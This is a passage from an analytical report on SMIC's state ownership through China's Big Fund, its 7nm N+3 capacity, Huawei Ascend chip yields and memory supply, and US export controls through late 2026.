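| 4.17% | The same new shares, as a share of all SMIC shares |
| 6.80% | All of Big Fund I's shares after the deal |
| 8.66% | All of Big Fund I's shares after the deal, as expected at signing in December 2025 |
| 8.96% | Big Fund I's disclosed interest on 7 January 2026 |

The first three figures come from China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund (2026), the fund's notice on the completed deal. SMIC forecast the 8.66% earlier, assuming the fund would keep all the Hong Kong shares it owned in November 2025, which it did not. The 8.96%, listed in Lixinger's *中芯国际(00981)*, represents 717 million shares. That total must include the shares the fund was due to receive, and the percentage matches what you get by dividing it by the roughly 8 billion shares that existed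 before the deal.

Cao and news reports called the fund SMIC's third-largest shareholder. This matches SMIC's list of registered holders, which ranks a Hong Kong custodian that holds shares for many investors first and a subsidiary of the state-owned China Information and Communication Technology Group (CICT) second. The list also counts the fund's Shanghai and Hong Kong shares separately. If each owner's shares are combined and the custodian is excluded, the fund is the second-largest disclosed shareholder, behind CICT, which holds 13.50%.

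### Share sales and the ageing fund

The fund had been reducing its Hong Kong holding for some time. It sold about 100 million shares between 13 June and 4 July 2025, which left it with 383 million, or 4.79% of SMIC. In the first half of 2026 it sold another 158 million. One set of sales in May reduced its disclosed interest from 8.08% to 7.99%. That interest must also have included the shares due from the SMIC North deal. By the end of June the fund had 225 million Hong Kong shares, down from 797 million in 2020.

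These sales were probably very profitable. The fund paid HK$6.59 a share for its first purchase in 2015, adjusted for a later ten-for-one share consolidation. The closing price shortly before 1 April 2026 was HK$50.70, between seven and eight times as much. The proceeds go to Big Fund I and its investors. SMIC receives none of the money, and Big Fund III has no automatic claim to it because it is a separate company.

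Caixin's *China’s ‘Big Fund’ Trims Chip Stakes as Early Investments Mature* (2026) treats the fund's sales across the chip industry as the planned exit of its earlier phases. *The Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings* (2026), a digest of Caixin's reporting, interprets them more pessimistically, as part of a shift from state support to "market-driven survival" in which companies can no longer count on the subsidies of the past decade.

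Big Fund I's sale of SMIC shares looks more like a planned exit than a retreat by the state. The fund's registered term ends on 25 September 2029, and in early 2026 it was also selling shares in chip designers and a silicon wafer maker. Big Fund II sold none of its SMIC shares in the first half of 2026, and Big Fund III had just committed $1.8 billion to SMIC South. The central fund's smaller share of the SMIC South injection is consistent with a retreat, but the state as a whole still supplied more than half.

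The SMIC North deal made it easier for Big Fund I to exit, because the fund exchanged a third of an unlisted factory, which it could not have sold on the open market, for listed shares that it can sell gradually. Caixin's *SMIC Buys Out Chip Unit For $5.8 Billion in Consolidation Push* (2025) also described the deal as helping state-backed investors to leave. The fund will have about 27 months to sell the shares between the end of the lock-up and the end of its term. It still owns 9.4% of SMIC South, which it could exchange for SMIC shares in the same way, although neither side has announced such a plan.

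Since July 2022, corruption investigations have brought down several executives, including Ding Wenwu, the fund's former general manager, and Lu Jun, a former president of its management firm, Sino IC Capital. Both were still awaiting trial in early 2026, according to *the Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings*, which does not connect either case with SMIC. Investors cited there expected the third phase to be more cautious and concentrate on materials, equipment and core technologies that China lacks. Sino IC Capital managed the first two phases, while the third manages itself, but nobody has shown that the scandal caused this change.

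### What the stakes give the state

SMIC still spends far more on factories than it earns from running them. In 2025 its capital spending was about $8.1 billion and its cash payments for plant and equipment were $8.40 billion. The two figures differ because payments can fall in a different year from the spending they cover. Operations brought in $3.19 billion, according to SMIC's *Announcement of 2025 Annual Results* (2026). SMIC covered the difference with loans, savings and capital from the minority owners of its subsidiaries. Its cash and deposits exceeded its debt by $3.37 billion at the end of 2024, but were $0.66 billion less than its debt a year later.

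The state's contribution is large by this measure, though smaller than the headline figure of $7.778 billion, because SMIC's own $3.66 billion only moves from one part of the group to another. The outside investors' $4.1 billion, paid in two instalments, equals about half of SMIC's capital spending for 2025, and Big Fund III's part less than a quarter. SMIC is also becoming better able to fund itself. Its operations generated $3.21 billion in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

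State capital matters most for the terms it accepts. SMIC's return on equity was 2.4% in 2024 and 3.3% in 2025. SMIC South's 2024 profit was a return of about 4% at the price the new investors paid. Many private investors also accept low current earnings from SMIC, as its high share price shows, but they can sell their shares on any trading day. An owner of SMIC South has to find a buyer for part of an unlisted company under US sanctions, and must usually offer the stake to the other owners first. Few commercial investors would put more than a billion dollars into SMIC South on those terms.

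The state's voting power in SMIC is divided among several shareholders. CICT, the first two Big Fund phases and two smaller state companies among the largest registered holders together own about 23% of the company. SMIC (2026) maintains that it had no controlling shareholder before or after the buyout. Huang Dengshan, the Big Fund vice-president on SMIC's nine-member board, had to abstain from the board's vote on the SMIC South agreement.

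There is less evidence that ownership lets the state decide who receives SMIC's scarcest wafers. Under the published terms for SMIC South, the funds have no right to choose its customers or divide its output between phone and AI chips, and SMIC runs daily operations. Officials could still press for particular customers in private, and SMIC has reason to listen if it expects to need more state capital.

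## From 7nm wafers to AI chips, 2024 to December 2026

SMIC's most advanced lines make Huawei's phone processors and a growing share of its Ascend AI chips. By late 2025 SMIC was producing chips on N+3, its third 7nm-class process, and Huawei reportedly expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. To ship that many, Huawei needs enough wafers, enough working dies on each wafer and enough memory to package with the dies.

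### The Kirin 9030 and N+3

TechInsights found SMIC's N+3 process in the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max phone. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) describes N+3 as an evolution of SMIC's 7nm-class technology that is still "significantly less scaled" than the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

STEEL Team and colleagues published detailed measurements of N+3 in June 2026. The process fits 113.4 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6, a refined 7nm-class process that uses some EUV. They estimate that a future N+4 process could reach about 138 million, on a par with TSMC's 5nm. N+3 is nearly a fifth less dense than that.

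The tightest wires on N+3 have a pitch of 32.5nm, compared with about 40nm on N+2 and N6. Double patterning cannot reach 32.5nm, so SMIC has to use quadruple patterning for this layer. The wires alternate between roughly 21.5nm and 24nm in width, an unevenness that repeated spacer steps tend to cause. N+4 would probably require quadruple patterning on two more wiring layers.

Huawei's Kirin 9030 matches N6 on density but is not a competitive phone chip. It performs like a three-year-old Android flagship, and its fastest core does less work at 4.5 watts than one of Apple's low-power cores does at 1 watt. STEEL Team and colleagues attribute this to both the process and Huawei's core designs.

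### Using N+3 for AI chips

TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026) concluded that N+3 would not be viable for data-centre AI chips. It argued that a new process using DUV machines would have low yields on dies much larger than a phone processor's. Yet according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, Huawei uses N+3 for the Ascend 950, which entered mass production in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI gives no die measurements to support this, so the evidence is weaker than for the Kirin.

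The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because Huawei made the dies smaller. The Ascend 910C, its best AI chip of 2025, had two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950 has two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably did this to improve yield, since the 950 depends much more on SMIC. By May, TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) itself suggested that smaller dies, joined by advanced packaging, could bring reasonable yields and large volumes.

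### Estimates of SMIC's 7nm capacity

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimated that SMIC would be able to process 45,000 wafers a month at 7nm and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called this estimate conservative. In February 2026, sources cited by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei gave a much lower figure for the whole of China, fewer than 20,000 wafers a month, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years (TrendForce, *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years*, 2026).

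Part of the gap probably exists because Patel and colleagues estimated capacity, while Nikkei's sources described output. A line that can process 7nm wafers may be making 14nm chips instead. CSIS's source estimated that in 2023 SMIC was using only a third of its advanced Shanghai capacity for 7nm.

SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told analysts in early 2026 that the company had bought some key equipment in advance but might not be able to set up production lines with it that year, because it did not yet have the supporting equipment (Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*). An estimate based on delivered machines would therefore count this capacity too early. N+3 also needs more patterning steps than N+2, so the same scanners process fewer wafers as SMIC switches to it.

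Tom's Hardware cites a note from the bank UBS to support a low figure. It interprets the note as giving China's total capacity at 28nm and below, including 7nm, as 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025. But the note describes these numbers as "capacity expansion", so they may be added capacity rather than total capacity.

SMIC does not publish its 7nm capacity. Its results for the third quarter of 2026, reported in 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026), show record revenue of $3.19 billion and total capacity of 1,116,800 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month, or about 496,000 12-inch wafers. They break down revenue by region, wafer size and use, but not by process. The most advanced research project listed in SMIC's 2026 interim report is at 28nm. The total capacity is compatible with a 7nm output of either 20,000 wafers a month (4% of the total) or 60,000 (12%).

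The results allow a rough check on the higher figure. At $10,000 each, an illustrative price close to what TSMC has charged, 60,000 7nm wafers a month would have brought in $1.8 billion in the quarter, nearly 60% of SMIC's wafer revenue. SMIC's other wafers would then have sold for an average of about $480 per 8-inch equivalent, less than half the company-wide average of about $1,008. That seems too low at a time when SMIC was raising prices for products in short supply. Unless SMIC sold its 7nm wafers for much less than $10,000 each, its output was probably well below 60,000 a month.

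Idle machines cannot explain much of the difference either. SMIC was using 97.3% of its stated capacity, which left unused capacity for only about 13,000 12-inch wafers a month across all its fabs. If the higher estimate of 7nm capacity is right, many of the 7nm lines must be making older chips, or SMIC must be leaving unfinished lines out of its stated capacity.

The target Nikkei reported looks ambitious. It requires about 80,000 more wafers a month at 7nm and below, while Zhao expected SMIC to add about 40,000 in 2026 across all generations of chips.

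Other companies will supply some of the growth. Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, can now make 7nm-class chips, according to Reuters sources cited in heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. The sources said Huawei had helped and expected output to reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Biren, a Chinese AI chip designer, plans to use the line. STEEL Team and colleagues report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong at the government's direction. SMIC would otherwise have little reason to give its best processes to its closest domestic rival. Several Huawei-linked companies are also building advanced fabs.

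### How many AI chips come from a wafer

A 12-inch wafer holds about 143 dies of 400 square millimetres or 80 of 665. The simple yield formula, e^(−AD), where A is die area and D is defect density, then gives the number of wafers needed for 1.5 million chips a year with two dies each. The defect densities in the table are illustrative because SMIC publishes none.

| Die size | Defects per cm² | Yield | Chips per wafer | Wafers per month |
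|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 mm² | 0.2 | 45% | 32 | 3,900 |
| 400 mm² | 0.5 | 14% | 9.7 | 13,000 |
| 665 mm² | 0.2 | 26% | 10.6 | 11,800 |
| 665 mm² | 0.5 | 3.6% | 1.4 | 87,000 |

In the first row, for example, about 64 of a wafer's 143 dies work (45%), enough for 32 chips. Making 1.5 million chips a year therefore takes about 47,000 wafers, or 3,900 a month. Huawei's smaller die cuts the number of wafers needed by two-thirds at the lower defect density and by 85% at the higher.

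The actual number of wafers needed could be higher, because packaging ruins some good dies, or lower, because chip designers often switch off a few faulty cores and sell dies that the formula counts as failures. Epoch AI uses a 70% yield for the Kirin 9020, an earlier phone chip, as an example. This yield implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that density, 1.5 million chips with 400-square-millimetre dies would need about 5,000 wafers a month.

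Phone chips are made on the same production lines. Making ten million chips a year the size of the Kirin 9030, about 140 square millimetres, would take 2,500 wafers a month at 0.2 defects per square centimetre and 3,700 at 0.5. If Huawei made 30 million phone chips and 1.5 million Ascends a year, it would need about 11,000 wafers a month at the lower defect rate and 24,000 at the higher. Nikkei's figure of under 20,000 wafers a month could be enough for the first but not the second.

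A poor yield would reduce the number of chips more than the profit on each. If a $10,000 wafer produced only ten working chips, it would add $1,000 to the cost of each, and Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the better version of the 950. This weakens TechInsights' argument that low yields would make such chips commercially unviable, though expensive memory and packaging also reduce the margin.

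### The dies that TSMC made

Huawei's past output is poor evidence of what SMIC can produce, because TSMC made many of the dies. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of US export controls. Huawei bought the wafers through another company, according to Epoch AI.

Huawei shipped about 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, which have one logic die each. Patel and colleagues expected it to ship 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs, which have two dies each. Together these chips needed roughly 2 million dies, so the TSMC stock alone could have covered both years, although Huawei also used dies from SMIC. Patel and colleagues expected the stock to run out by mid-2026. The 950 is therefore a much better test of SMIC than any earlier Ascend.

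### The shortage of high-bandwidth memory

Most leading AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies placed beside the logic dies. Without fast memory, the logic dies are idle much of the time because they lack data.

The United States announced controls on HBM exports to China on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates. They put China's total stock at 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each.

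China was only beginning to produce its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Its main memory maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), received about $2 billion from Big Fund III. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make around 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. They predicted that without smuggling, Ascend production would fall that year.

Epoch AI instead estimates that production will nearly double, from 800,000 to 1.5 million:

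| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled earlier | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The two forecasts give almost the same figure for how many chips Chinese HBM can support. They differ mainly because Huawei designed the 950PR to work without it. The 950PR moves 1.6 terabytes of data a second to and from memory, compared with 4 terabytes for the 950DT. Huawei intends it for prefill, the stage in which an AI model reads a prompt, which takes a lot of computation for each byte of data. Generating the answer depends more on memory speed. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory unsuitable for large-scale use of leading models, and the 950PR is a narrower product. HBM therefore limits Huawei's production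 of its best chips more than the total number of chips it can make.

The smuggling estimate is the weakest part of this breakdown. Epoch AI inferred it from unusually high revenue at two distributors and calls it highly speculative, but smuggling accounts for only 80,000 of the chips made with 2026 supplies.

### Ascend output compared with Nvidia's

Chip counts overstate Huawei's position, because each Ascend is much less powerful than a current Nvidia chip. Epoch AI converts both companies' output into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing performance of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. Huawei's 1.5 million chips equal 880,000 H100-equivalents, while Nvidia's 5.9 million equal 23 million. Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% even at the extremes of the estimate.

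A 950 counts as about half an H100, so the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM would provide around 120,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.5% of Nvidia's output. Measured by memory bandwidth, their share would be 1.4%.

These figures describe theoretical performance. Huawei's chips probably achieve less of it than Nvidia's because Huawei's software is less mature. Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them, and it plans a system of up to 8,192 chips for late 2026. How well this works depends on how much data has to travel between distant chips.

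### Competition for SMIC's wafers

*China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes manufacturing capacity as a more immediate constraint than chip design ability. Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are increasing production of their own AI chips. They compete with Huawei for wafers and HBM, and Huawei's phone chips use some of the same wafer capacity.

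Patel and colleagues disagreed in 2025, forecasting that SMIC would no longer hold back Ascend production by the end of that year. They wrote that SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies with less than 10% of its advanced capacity. But SMIC might still not have enough wafers for customers other than Huawei, and the forecast relied on a capacity estimate that looks high given SMIC's revenue.

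HBM supply probably limits production of the 950DT in 2026, while wafer supply may limit production of the 950PR and smaller designers' chips. Chips that avoid HBM still need logic dies, so Huawei's workaround for the memory shortage increases demand on SMIC.

That pressure is likely to grow. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Huawei brought its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, forward by three quarters to early 2027. Epoch AI expects the 960 to double the 950's performance while still using the N+3 process. If so, most of the gain must come from using more silicon per chip, which means fewer chips per wafer.

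Memory supply is growing quickly. SemiAnalysis, the firm that employs Patel and the STEEL Team, expects CXMT to increase the wafers it uses for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. CXMT reported rising yields and capacity in November 2026 (Zhang (2026), in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*), but its figures covered memory in general rather than HBM alone.

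Zhao told reporters that month that the industry expected a severe capacity shortage in 2027, lasting until at least mid-2028. According to Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, supplies of AI-related memory might then match demand while computing chips remained scarce. This fits the view that logic wafers will become the tighter limit, but it is weak evidence about SMIC's 7nm lines. The AI-related products Zhao credited for SMIC's growth were power chips, specialty memory and controllers, not AI processors.

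### Export controls since December 2024

The HBM controls left a gap because CXMT was still not on the Entity List as of September 2025. The company had stockpiled years' worth of tools in case it was added. Patel and colleagues also pointed out that Washington usually exempts Dutch and Japanese toolmakers from its rules, and that their governments often adopt matching controls six months later or not at all. This gives Chinese companies time to stock up, as they did in 2023. ASML could still sell its 1980-series scanners to China, including to some SMIC facilities.

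The Dutch export controls limit the precision of the scanners ASML can sell to China. According to heise, those scanners align layers to within 1.5nm, while ASML's best machines achieve less than 1nm. The difference matters more for N+3 than for N+2 because quadruple patterning leaves less room for misplaced cuts.

China has made progress with its own lithography machines, but not at this level. In November 2026 Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment showed a model of a new dry scanner, a type that prints less finely than immersion machines. Epoch AI does not expect advanced Chinese lithography machines until after 2030.

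The latest US rule, in force since 19 November 2026, concentrates on other ways for China to obtain computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes three main changes:

- Data centres need a licence to use advanced chips to provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China.
- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many US-owned customers.
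- Foundries and packaging companies have fewer ways to show that an advanced die from an unapproved designer is not a restricted AI chip.

The change for foundries makes it harder for Huawei to get more dies from TSMC through another company. China's foreign ministry called the new restrictions "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). None of the three changes takes away machines SMIC already has. They make foreign computing power harder to get, which gives Chinese AI companies more reason to compete for SMIC's wafers.
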